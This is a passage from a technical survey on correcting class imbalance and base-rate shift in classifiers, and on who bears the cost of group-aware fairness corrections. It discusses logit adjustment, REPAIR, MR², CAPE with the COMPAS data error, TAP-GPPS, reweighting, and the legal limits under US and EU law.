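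Choosing β by recall on the test images also makes the result look slightly too good. Five runs at the chosen setting averaged 30.1%, compared with 29.4% for β = 1. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, where average recall rose from 79.0% to 81.4%. On CIFAR-100 the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

### What the common classes lose

The gains came with lower accuracy on head classes in all four of the larger datasets in the same study. These were ImageNet-LT, Places-LT, iNaturalist 2018 (8,142 species) and a set of objects cropped from the LVIS photographs (1,203 classes).

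| Dataset | Head recall: no offset | β = 1 | Chosen β | Tail recall: no offset | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 66.0% | 62.1% | 61.1% | 8.8% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Places-LT | 38.5% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 24.2% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| LVIS objects | 45.5% | 43.0% | 40.9% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 3.3% |

On the first three datasets, the tail classes gained more points than the head classes lost. On the LVIS objects, most of the benefit went to the medium classes, whose recall rose from 9% to 27%. Some tail classes there have a single training image, and an offset cannot make up for features the network never learned.

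If the deployment mix resembles the training data, a one-point change in recall affects many more cases in a head class than in a tail class. Two of the studies already described show the trade-off on CIFAR-100 at 100 to 1. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong found that the logit-adjusted loss with τ = 1 lowered balanced error by 5.3 points. Cortes, Mao and colleagues tested the same loss, under the name Balanced Softmax, with a slightly deeper network and found that it lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.7 points, from 70.1% to 65.4%. In a population with the training mix, that means 47 more errors per 1,000 cases.

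Cortes, Mao and colleagues also tested logit adjustment with a tuned τ, which reached 70.2% accuracy, about the same as with no correction. The tuned loss differs from Balanced Softmax only in τ, so cross-validation on imbalanced data presumably pushed τ towards zero, which removes the protection for rare classes. Tuning τ on balanced error avoids this.

Better features can make up for part of the loss. Contrastive learning trains a network to give images of the same class similar internal representations. Zhu and colleagues combined one such method with β = 1 on ImageNet-LT. Head recall was 66.0%, the same as for the ordinary network without an offset, and tail recall was 36.3%. Raising β in that network again lowered head recall, to 64.6%, and raised tail recall, to 39.9%.

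### When no fixed offset can work

Even the best possible offset may not be enough. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on many more photographs of cats than of leopards.

| Photograph | Probability of cat | Probability of leopard | Cat's lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leopard, clearly visible | 56% | 44% | 0.24 |
| A leopard, distant and partly hidden | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
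| A cat | 67% | 33% | 0.71 |

Correcting both leopards requires raising the leopard logit by more than 0.85, but the cat stays correct only if the increase is less than 0.71. No single adjustment, whether computed from class counts or tuned, can therefore classify all three correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove the general rule, which compares two cases with the same two candidate classes. The rare class is truly more probable in the first case, and the common class is in the second. If the model gives the common class at least as large a lead in the first case as in the second, no fixed offset can correct both. When the problem has only two classes, this amounts to a ranking error, which no threshold can fix.

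Their method, REPAIR, keeps the original model and reorders its ten highest-scoring classes in three steps:

1. It learns an offset for each class from held-out labelled cases, instead of computing it from class counts. For classes with few such cases, it pulls the offset towards the average for classes of similar frequency.
2. It compares each class with every rival on the list, using the differences in score, rank, log frequency and log probability. For some datasets it also uses a measure of similarity, such as how many symptoms two diseases share.
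3. It adds a weighted sum of these comparisons, averaged over the rivals, to the class's score.

The comparisons are less flexible than they sound because, once averaged, the four differences depend only on how the class's score, rank and frequency compare with the averages on the list. If the list contained only cat and leopard, the correction would reduce to a multiple of the score difference plus a constant, which could not classify all three photographs correctly. REPAIR can therefore help only where rank or similarity adds information, and its results depend on how often that happens.

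The researchers tested it on nine datasets. The table gives the share of correct first choices on five of them, first for rare classes, then for frequent ones. Rare classes here are the 80% with the fewest training examples.

| Dataset | No correction | Logit adjustment | Learned offsets only | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | 37.5% / 60.0% | 41.7% / 58.9% | 41.1% / 59.3% | 42.2% / 58.4% |
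| ImageNet-LT | 47.4% / 76.7% | 59.5% / 68.1% | 59.9% / 67.8% | 60.8% / 65.7% |
| Places-LT | 46.3% / 37.9% | 47.9% / 30.4% | 46.9% / 37.4% | 48.2% / 34.1% |
| GMDB (rare diseases) | 62.9% / 64.7% | 78.8% / 65.1% | 78.5% / 66.5% | 79.6% / 67.4% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 41.2% / 80.0% | 52.9% / 73.3% | 54.1% / 80.0% | 81.2% / 90.7% |

On the three image datasets, a fixed offset accounted for most of the improvement. The comparisons raised rare-class accuracy by about one further point and lowered accuracy on frequent classes. Results varied more across the four text datasets. The comparisons added almost nothing to the learned offsets for recognising emotions, but they raised rare-class accuracy by 5.5 points for recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant.

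GMDB contains facial photographs and clinical descriptions of patients with 508 genetic conditions. Ordinary logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarer conditions by 16 points without reducing it on the others. REPAIR was about a point more accurate than learned offsets alone on both groups. Removing the information on shared symptoms changed each of REPAIR's scores by less than 0.1 points.

The RareBench result comes from only 32 patients. The model had trained on photographs and text but had to diagnose these patients from text alone. The reported 95% confidence interval for REPAIR's overall gain over learned offsets runs from 6 to 31 points, so some benefit is likely but its size is very uncertain.

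All these figures exclude cases where the correct class was not among the model's top ten, because reordering the list cannot help there. A model that favours common diseases will probably leave rare ones off the list more often, so the figures may overstate how well it serves patients with rare diseases.

A correction for class imbalance has to match the model's current bias, which the original class counts may no longer describe. In one network trained on Places-LT, the last layer had already been trained separately on class-balanced samples, and the network did better on rare scenes than on frequent ones even without an offset. Logit adjustment based on the original counts corrected for the imbalance a second time and lowered accuracy on the frequent classes by 7.5 points. Weight normalisation reduced their accuracy to zero. When Zhu and colleagues used a network with ordinary training,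 however, weight normalisation did slightly better on Places-LT than Balanced Softmax.

Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, estimate the offset with a small module attached to the network instead of computing it from class counts. The module has one output per class, and each training example raises only the output for its own class, so common classes end up with higher outputs. In a simplified model, the output grows roughly with the logarithm of the class count, which is the form used in logit adjustment. Subtracting these outputs from the logits gave results competitive with standard logit adjustment on long-tailed CIFAR. However, the module tends to overestimate the frequency of classes whose internal representations are widely scattered, and subtracting too large an offset would put those classes at a disadvantage.

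### Classes that stay hard when the data are balanced

Scattered classes often have low recall even when every class has the same number of examples. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard network trained on the full, nearly balanced ImageNet recognises its best class 100% of the time and its worst 16% of the time. Logit adjustment has no effect here because equal priors give every class the same offset. LDAM likewise gives every class the same margin.

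MR² bases the margins on the features instead of the class counts. It has two parts. The first divides the logits by a margin proportional to the cube root of the average squared length of a class's representations, which grows with their scatter. A class with twice the average squared length therefore gets a margin 1.26 times as large. The cube root minimises an upper bound on the error for a fixed average margin. The second part penalises pairs of examples from the same class that lie unusually far apart, which makes scattered classes more compact.

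The researchers ranked the classes by accuracy and divided them into three equal groups.

| Dataset and training | Easy classes | Medium classes | Hard classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 84.5% | 71.0% | 56.7% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-100, LDAM | 84.7% | 71.2% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, MR² | 85.9% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 91.1% | 78.3% | 56.4% | 75.2% |
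| ImageNet, LDAM | 91.5% | 78.6% | 56.1% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet, MR² | 91.5% | 79.7% | 59.6% | 76.9% |

Unlike the offsets for long-tailed data, MR² raised accuracy on some classes without lowering it on others. On CIFAR-100, class-specific margins alone raised accuracy on the hard classes by 3.7 points, while a uniform margin lowered it by 0.2, so the gain came from making the margins unequal. The method improved accuracy on hard classes with every network the researchers tried, including several with extensive pretraining.

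The gap between easy and hard classes is still large. It fell from 27.8 to 24.0 points on CIFAR-100 and from 34.7 to 31.9 points on ImageNet.

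## Corrections that use group membership, and who bears their cost

The offsets, weights and margins described so far treat everyone in a class alike, which is not enough after a group-conditional prior shift. In the East and West example, the two districts have equal populations, and illness stays at 30% in East but rises from 30% to 50% in West. An analyst who ignores the districts sees illness rise from 30% to 40% overall and corrects everyone's probabilities for that change. Someone to whom the old model gave a 50% risk now gets 61%. That person's true risk is 50% in East and 70% in West, so the correction overestimates risk in East and underestimates it in West.

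Applying the same formula to each district separately gives the right answer, but the analyst needs to know each district's new base rate and where everyone lives. The methods in this section use that kind of information. They differ in what they try to make equal, which largely decides which group is made worse off.

### Matching each group's new base rate

Proportional equality asks that positive predictions differ between groups in the same ratio as actual positives do. Biswas and Mukherjee (2021), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, measure departures from it as:

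gap = | base rate of A / base rate of B − positive rate of A / positive rate of B |

The base rates come from the deployment population, so the target moves when illness does. After the rise in West, the screening test gives positive results to 45% of people there and 31% in East. Illness is 1.67 times as common in West and positive results are 1.45 times as common, so the gap is 0.22. Under demographic parity the second ratio would be 1 and the gap 0.67. (The measure depends on which group goes on top. With East on top, the test's gap is 0.09.)

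The criterion depends on how many people are flagged in each group, not on whether those people are ill. A program that flagged a random 30% of people in East and 50% in West would satisfy it, as would one that flagged 3% and 5%. Biswas and Mukherjee therefore also track the prevalence difference, which is the distance between a group's positive rate and its base rate. This rules out the 3% and 5% program but not the random one, because missed cases and false alarms cancel out. In West, the test misses 100 ill people and raises 50 false alarms per 1,000 people, yet the prevalence difference is only 5 points.

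Their algorithm, CAPE, tries to keep this difference small in every group:

1. For each group, draw ten samples of its training data in which 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of cases are positive, and train a classifier on each.
2. In deployment, estimate the group's new base rate from unlabelled cases, with a method related to the estimators described earlier.
3. Run all ten classifiers on the group and keep the one whose positive rate is closest to the estimate.

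The prevalence difference is then at most the sum of three terms: the error in the estimated base rate, the distance between a classifier's positive rate and the share of positives it was trained on, and half the grid spacing. With errors of 4 and 3 points and a spacing of 10, the limit is 12 points. The theorem assumes the second term is small for all ten classifiers. Good classifiers would violate this assumption, since a perfect one flags the same people whatever share of positives it was trained on. But for the proof to work, the assumption only has to hold for the classifier whose training share is nearest to the estimated rate.

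The synthetic training data had 50% positives in each group. When the test data had 20% positives in one group and 80% in the other, CAPE classified 89% and 91% of cases correctly, compared with 86% and 88% for an ordinary classifier. The gap in proportional equality, calculated with the second group in the numerator, was 0.20 with CAPE and 1.43 with the ordinary classifier. The comparison does not include ordinary posterior correction by group, which addresses the same shift without training ten classifiers, so it is unclear how much the ensemble adds.

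### A rise in reoffending that came from a data error

The motivating example for CAPE was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records it had compiled of defendants scored in Broward County, Florida. Biswas and Mukherjee trained on people scored in 2013 and tested on those scored in 2014. Recorded reoffending rose from 33% to 64% among white defendants and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants.

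A doubling within a year is implausible, and a mistake in the data explains it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the records by date. ProPublica followed people until the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. It removed the later defendants who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had, so everyone scored after that date in the published two-year file is a reoffender.

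Of these 998 people, 557 were Black and 322 were white. Biswas and Mukherjee's sample sizes indicate that they used this file. Removing these people from their 2014 data leaves reoffending rates of roughly 40% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants. The rise disappears, and the rate for Black defendants is lower than in 2013.

The mistake makes the file a fair test of the algorithm because it produced a class-prior shift. The extra reoffenders resembled the others, with 62% of them scored as medium or high risk compared with 63% of those before the cutoff. Barenstein's results fit such a shift, since removing the extra people lowered the score's PPV from 61% to 52% but left its recall at 63% and its false positive rate at 32%. The file is not evidence that real base rates move this far in a year.

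On the 2014 data, an ordinary classifier predicted reoffending for 28% of white and 54% of Black defendants, close to the 2013 rates. The two groups' miss rates differed by 29 points and their false positive rates by 13. CAPE reduced these differences to 3 and 8 points. In the faulty file, the odds of reoffending had risen 3.6-fold for white defendants and 2.5-fold for Black defendants, so CAPE flagged both groups more readily, especially white defendants, which brought the error rates closer together. This result depended on how ProPublica's mistake happened to affect each group, and a real shift could just as easily push the error rates apart.

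The second real dataset, a US survey of medical expenditure, had hardly any shift. The share of heavy users (people with ten or more uses of medical care) stayed at 25% among white respondents and fell from 12.4% to 11.7% among non-white respondents. CAPE's accuracy was 84.9%, against 84.3% for the ordinary classifier. One of the other fairness methods predicted that no non-white respondent would be a heavy user, and was as accurate as CAPE for that group.

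### Restoring demographic parity after a shift

TAP-GPPS, which Asiaee and Aryan designed for developers who must keep demographic parity, has five steps:

1. Train a model that gives calibrated probabilities within each group, and record each group's base rate.
2. Estimate each group's new base rate from unlabelled deployment cases.
3. Correct each group's probabilities with its own importance weights.
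4. For each candidate positive rate, such as 10%, 20% or 30%, find the threshold in each group that produces it. Raising a threshold can only lower the positive rate, so repeated halving of the interval finds it quickly.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest estimated error.

The last step needs no labels from deployment. If features given class and group are stable, the old recall and false positive rate at each threshold still hold, and the expected error is:

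error = sum over groups of group's share × [ base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR ]

The earlier blood test example shows how the thresholds affect people. Suppose test results in both districts again follow N(2,1) for the ill and N(0,1) for the healthy, and a clinic either uses the most accurate threshold for each district or flags 40% of people in each. The counts are per 1,000 people.

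| | East, most accurate | West, most accurate | East, 40% flagged | West, 40% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| Risk of illness at the cut | 50% | 50% | 24% | 70% |
| Recall | 72% | 84% | 87% | 72% |
| Ill people missed | 85 | 79 | 38 | 139 |
| False alarms | 54 | 79 | 138 | 39 |

Average accuracy falls only from 85.1% to 82.3%, but the clinic now misses 60 more ill people per 1,000 in West, the district where illness has just risen, and turns away some people whose risk of being ill is nearly 70%. In East, it detects more ill people but raises far more false alarms. If a positive result brings something desirable whatever the true class, such as a place on a training course, the same numbers look much better for people in both districts.

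Asiaee and Aryan found a similar drawback in their experiments. On synthetic data, the base rates of two groups swapped from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. TAP-GPPS reduced the parity gap from the unadapted classifier's 0.106 to 0.020, but it lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

Most of the improvement came from the thresholds. Setting them on the uncorrected probabilities gave a parity gap of 0.023. This is expected because posterior correction preserves the order of people within a group. A developer who wants to flag 40% of a group will flag the same people with or without the correction, and does not need to know the base rate. The correction matters for choosing how many people to flag and for estimating the error.

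On the Adult census data, the loss of accuracy depended on how far apart the groups' base rates were. With target rates of 20% and 25%, the parity gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004, while accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. Under a moderate shift, with rates of 15% and 40%, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With rates of 8% and 45%, TAP-GPPS was 80.6% accurate.

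### Reweighting away a difference in base rates

Kamiran–Calders reweighting, published in 2012, changes the training data instead of the thresholds. It weights each person so that group and class become statistically independent:

weight = P(group) × P(class) / P(group and class)

Suppose 13.5% of a minority and 10% of a majority are ill, and the training data include 200 people from the minority and 800 from the majority.

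| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, ill | 27 | 0.79 | 21.4 |
| Minority, healthy | 173 | 1.03 | 178.6 |
| Majority, ill | 80 | 1.07 | 85.6 |
| Majority, healthy | 720 | 0.99 | 714.4 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 10.7%, the rate in the whole dataset. The majority supplies most of the data, so its original rate was already close to 10.7%, and the minority's rate changes more.

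A large-sample logistic regression that uses group as a feature would lower the log-odds of everyone in the minority by 0.26 and raise those of everyone in the majority by 0.08. With a 50% threshold, it would flag people in the minority only if their true risk exceeded 57%, compared with 48% for the majority. Developers often include group to reduce missed cases, but here it means that people in the group with more illness need a higher true risk to be flagged.

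Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the effect in simulations with accurate labels. They drew 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and base rate, and trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights. The table gives their logistic regression results for the group with the higher base rate.

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to this rise |
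|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

In the first row, the minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap in miss rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and about three quarters of that narrowing came from the minority's higher miss rate. An audit of the gap alone would count this as a success. Among 10,000 people from both groups, the model missed roughly 16 more ill people in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it would not have revealed the harm to the minority either.

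The direction was the same for all six classifiers, with increases of 3.9 to 6.2 points for a minority with the higher base rate. The decision tree did worst in one respect, because reweighting opened a gap of 4.3 points between miss rates that had been almost equal. In these simulations, only the group label distinguished the groups. The effect may be different when a developer leaves race out of a model and other features partly stand in for it.

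#### When a group's cases go unrecorded

The same weights can help when a low base rate reflects poor records. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. Women from ethnic and racial minorities in the US are less likely to be screened or treated for it, so their records may understate how often they have it. Raising their predicted risk would then correct an error in the labels. Similarly, a model that accurately reproduces past loan decisions that discriminated against Black applicants is not a good model.

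How much reweighting helps again depends on group size. In the earlier example, 20% of people in both groups are ill, but one group's records show only 15%. If the groups are equally large, reweighting moves both rates to 17.5%, which halves the under-recorded group's error but gives the other group an error of the same size. If the under-recorded group is only a tenth of the population, both rates move to 19.5%, which is nearly right. A small group therefore gains more from reweighting than a large one when its cases are under-recorded, and loses more when its higher rate is real. The simulations did not include under-recording, so they do not test the favourable case, and a developer cannot tell from the weights which case applies.

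#### The same idea applied to shortcuts

Prevalence calibration, which Kina and Petersen developed for X-rays with and without a chest drain, does something similar after training. It adjusts each group's odds:

new odds = old odds × (common odds / group's odds in training)

In the training data, 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and 75% of the images without a collapsed lung showed no drain. If the classes are equally common, the base rate of collapsed lung is 75% among images with a drain and 25% among those without one. Adjusting both groups to a common rate of 50% then lowers a predicted risk of 80% to 57% for an image with a drain, and raises a predicted risk of 40% to 67% for an image without one. The image without a drain now ranks higher, which is why the method helps with untreated patients whose lungs have collapsed.

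The researchers fitted a separate calibration curve for each group on validation images, weighting the classes equally. They then measured one AUC on images where the drain was a misleading cue and another on images where it was a helpful one. The harmonic mean of the two was 0.73, compared with 0.56 after retraining the network's last layer on group-balanced data. The test set had 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so an AUC of 0.73 on half of them has a standard error of about 0.07. The improvement over the uncorrected model is far larger than this error, but small differences between methods are not reliable.

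To use the curves, someone must know whether each new image shows a drain. An alternative method needs that group label only during training, when it adds a penalty if average scores differ between the two groups among ill patients or among healthy patients. It outperformed the other training-time methods in the comparison.

### Balancing every combination of group and class

Two groups and two classes give four combinations, which Ma and colleagues call cells. Full balancing adds examples to the three smaller cells until they match the largest. It goes further than Kamiran–Calders weights, which leave group sizes and overall class frequencies unchanged. Full balancing removes both imbalance mechanisms described earlier, and it also sets the base rate to 50%, which affects probabilities in the way already described for balanced training.

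As in the earlier blood test example, recall can still differ between groups if the illness is harder to detect in one of them. Ma and colleagues prove that with more data and a better generator of synthetic examples, the recall gap approaches that of an ideally balanced classifier, which may be well above zero.

Their adaptive method, ACASA, drops the requirement that the cells be equal and searches for the mixture with the smallest recall gap:

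1. Start with no added examples.
2. Try enlarging or shrinking the addition to one cell at a time, and measure the recall gap and the error of each version by cross-validation on real cases.
3. Discard any version whose error exceeds that of the original data by more than a set amount, here one percentage point.
4. Accept the version with the smallest recall gap if it improves on the current one by more than 0.3 points. Otherwise search a wider neighbourhood, and stop if that also fails.

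In the simulation, group A's training data had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives, and group B's had 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. Each figure below is an average over 200 runs.

| Method | Recall gap | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by weights | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
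| ACASA with weights | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

ACASA narrowed the gap by about a further seven points with almost no loss of accuracy. Balancing of any kind raised accuracy substantially, in good part because the test set contains equal numbers from all four cells. In a population with the original frequencies, the unbalanced classifier may be more accurate. We also cannot tell from a gap of 14.5 points whether B's recall rose or A's fell, a distinction that mattered a great deal for Kamiran–Calders weights.

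A recall of 60% measured on 1,000 positives has a standard error of 1.5 points, five times the improvement that ACASA's acceptance rule requires. Comparing versions on the same cases removes some of this noise, but with a smaller group the search would probably choose versions because of chance differences. When Ma and colleagues reduced group B to a few dozen cases in other simulations, the results of augmentation became unstable.

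They also tried the method on the COMPAS data with men and women as the groups. Full balancing reduced the recall gap, and ACASA reduced it further, mostly in its first step. A developer who needs the gap below a fixed limit can then adjust the thresholds for each group. After this adjustment, full balancing could predict less well on these data than no balancing, whereas ACASA did better than both.

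### Partial correction when a group is small

A full correction can depend heavily on data from very few people. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a simpler change than the ones above, in which the groups' shares of the population change but base rates and features within each group do not. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of 500 training cases and half of the deployment population. Full correction gives its five members half the total weight, so each counts as much as 99 people from the majority. The effective sample size falls from 500 to about 20.

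They bound the expected error by a sum of two terms. One grows with the squared distance between the weight given to the minority and its deployment share. The other is the sampling error:

(minority weight)² / minority cases + (majority weight)² / majority cases

The first term favours the deployment share and the second favours the training share, so the lowest bound lies in between:

minority weight = (1 − γ) × deployment share + γ × training share

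The shrinkage γ is between 0 and 1. It should be larger when the minority has few cases or when the groups would need similar models anyway, and it approaches 0 as the data grow. Its exact value depends on unknown constants, so the developer chooses it by cross-validation.

In a synthetic test with 2,000 cases, the minority's share was 10% in training and 50% in deployment. The best weight was about 30%, halfway between them. Its average loss was 0.542, compared with 0.556 for full correction and 0.551 for none, but the loss varied by about 0.04 from run to run. The table gives accuracy on Adult in the extreme case, where women made up 1% of the training data.

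| Training cases | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

With 500 cases, partial correction beat full correction by about a point and varied much less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 2.2). Its advantage over no correction was too small to distinguish from noise. With five women and three-fold cross-validation, half of the score in each fold depends on one or two people, which leaves little evidence for choosing γ. The gain over no correction was clearer on COMPAS. When one group's share rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy was 65.2% without correction, 66.8% with partial correction and 66.5% with full correction.

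The paper's title refers to a way that evaluations of fairness methods can mislead. In one experiment on Adult, a demographic-parity penalty seemed to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. Partial correction without the penalty reached 77.5%, so the penalty had lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and only looked helpful because the baseline used the wrong population mix. The logic is sound, but the baseline figure is puzzling. The baseline model was trained on 1,000 cases, 5% of them women, yet an uncorrected model in the table above reached 82.3% with the same number of cases and only 1% women.

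The theory concerns group shares, but the same compromise seems sensible for base rates. A hospital with little data on one group could move that group's estimated base rate part of the way towards the overall estimate.

### What a developer can know and may use

Base-rate estimates for small groups are noisy even when the method is right. If the clinic has screening results for 100 people in West, the estimated share of ill people has a standard error of 7 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. With an estimate at the lower end, the correction would assign a 36% risk to a person whose true risk is 50%. Dividing people by several characteristics at once soon produces groups of this size. CAPE also trains separate classifiers for every group, which Biswas and Mukherjee say may be inappropriate for small groups.

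Even demographic parity, which needs no labels, is hard to check in small groups. If the underlying rate of positive results is 40% in two groups of 100 people, the observed rates will typically differ by several percentage points by chance.

Developers often do not know who belongs to which group. CAPE, TAP-GPPS and prevalence calibration by separate curves all need each person's group in deployment, while Kamiran–Calders weights and synthetic augmentation need it only in the training data. Guessing membership from an address or a surname weakens the correction. If the guess is wrong for a fifth of the people assigned to each district, the apparent rates of illness in East and West are 34% and 46% instead of 30% and 50%. People assigned to the wrong district also get that district's correction instead of their own.

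Even when a developer knows people's group membership, the law may forbid using it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out setting separate thresholds for those groups in a hiring test. Training weights don't set an explicit cutoff, but in the example above they amount to cutoffs of 57% and 48%, and a court might treat them the same way. US credit rules have also long barred most lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many lenders lack the data for any of these methods.

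In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin and on health unless a listed exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Permission to process the data does not make it lawful to treat people differently because of it. For example, the GDPR does not specially protect data on sex, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers use accurate statistics to charge men and women different premiums.
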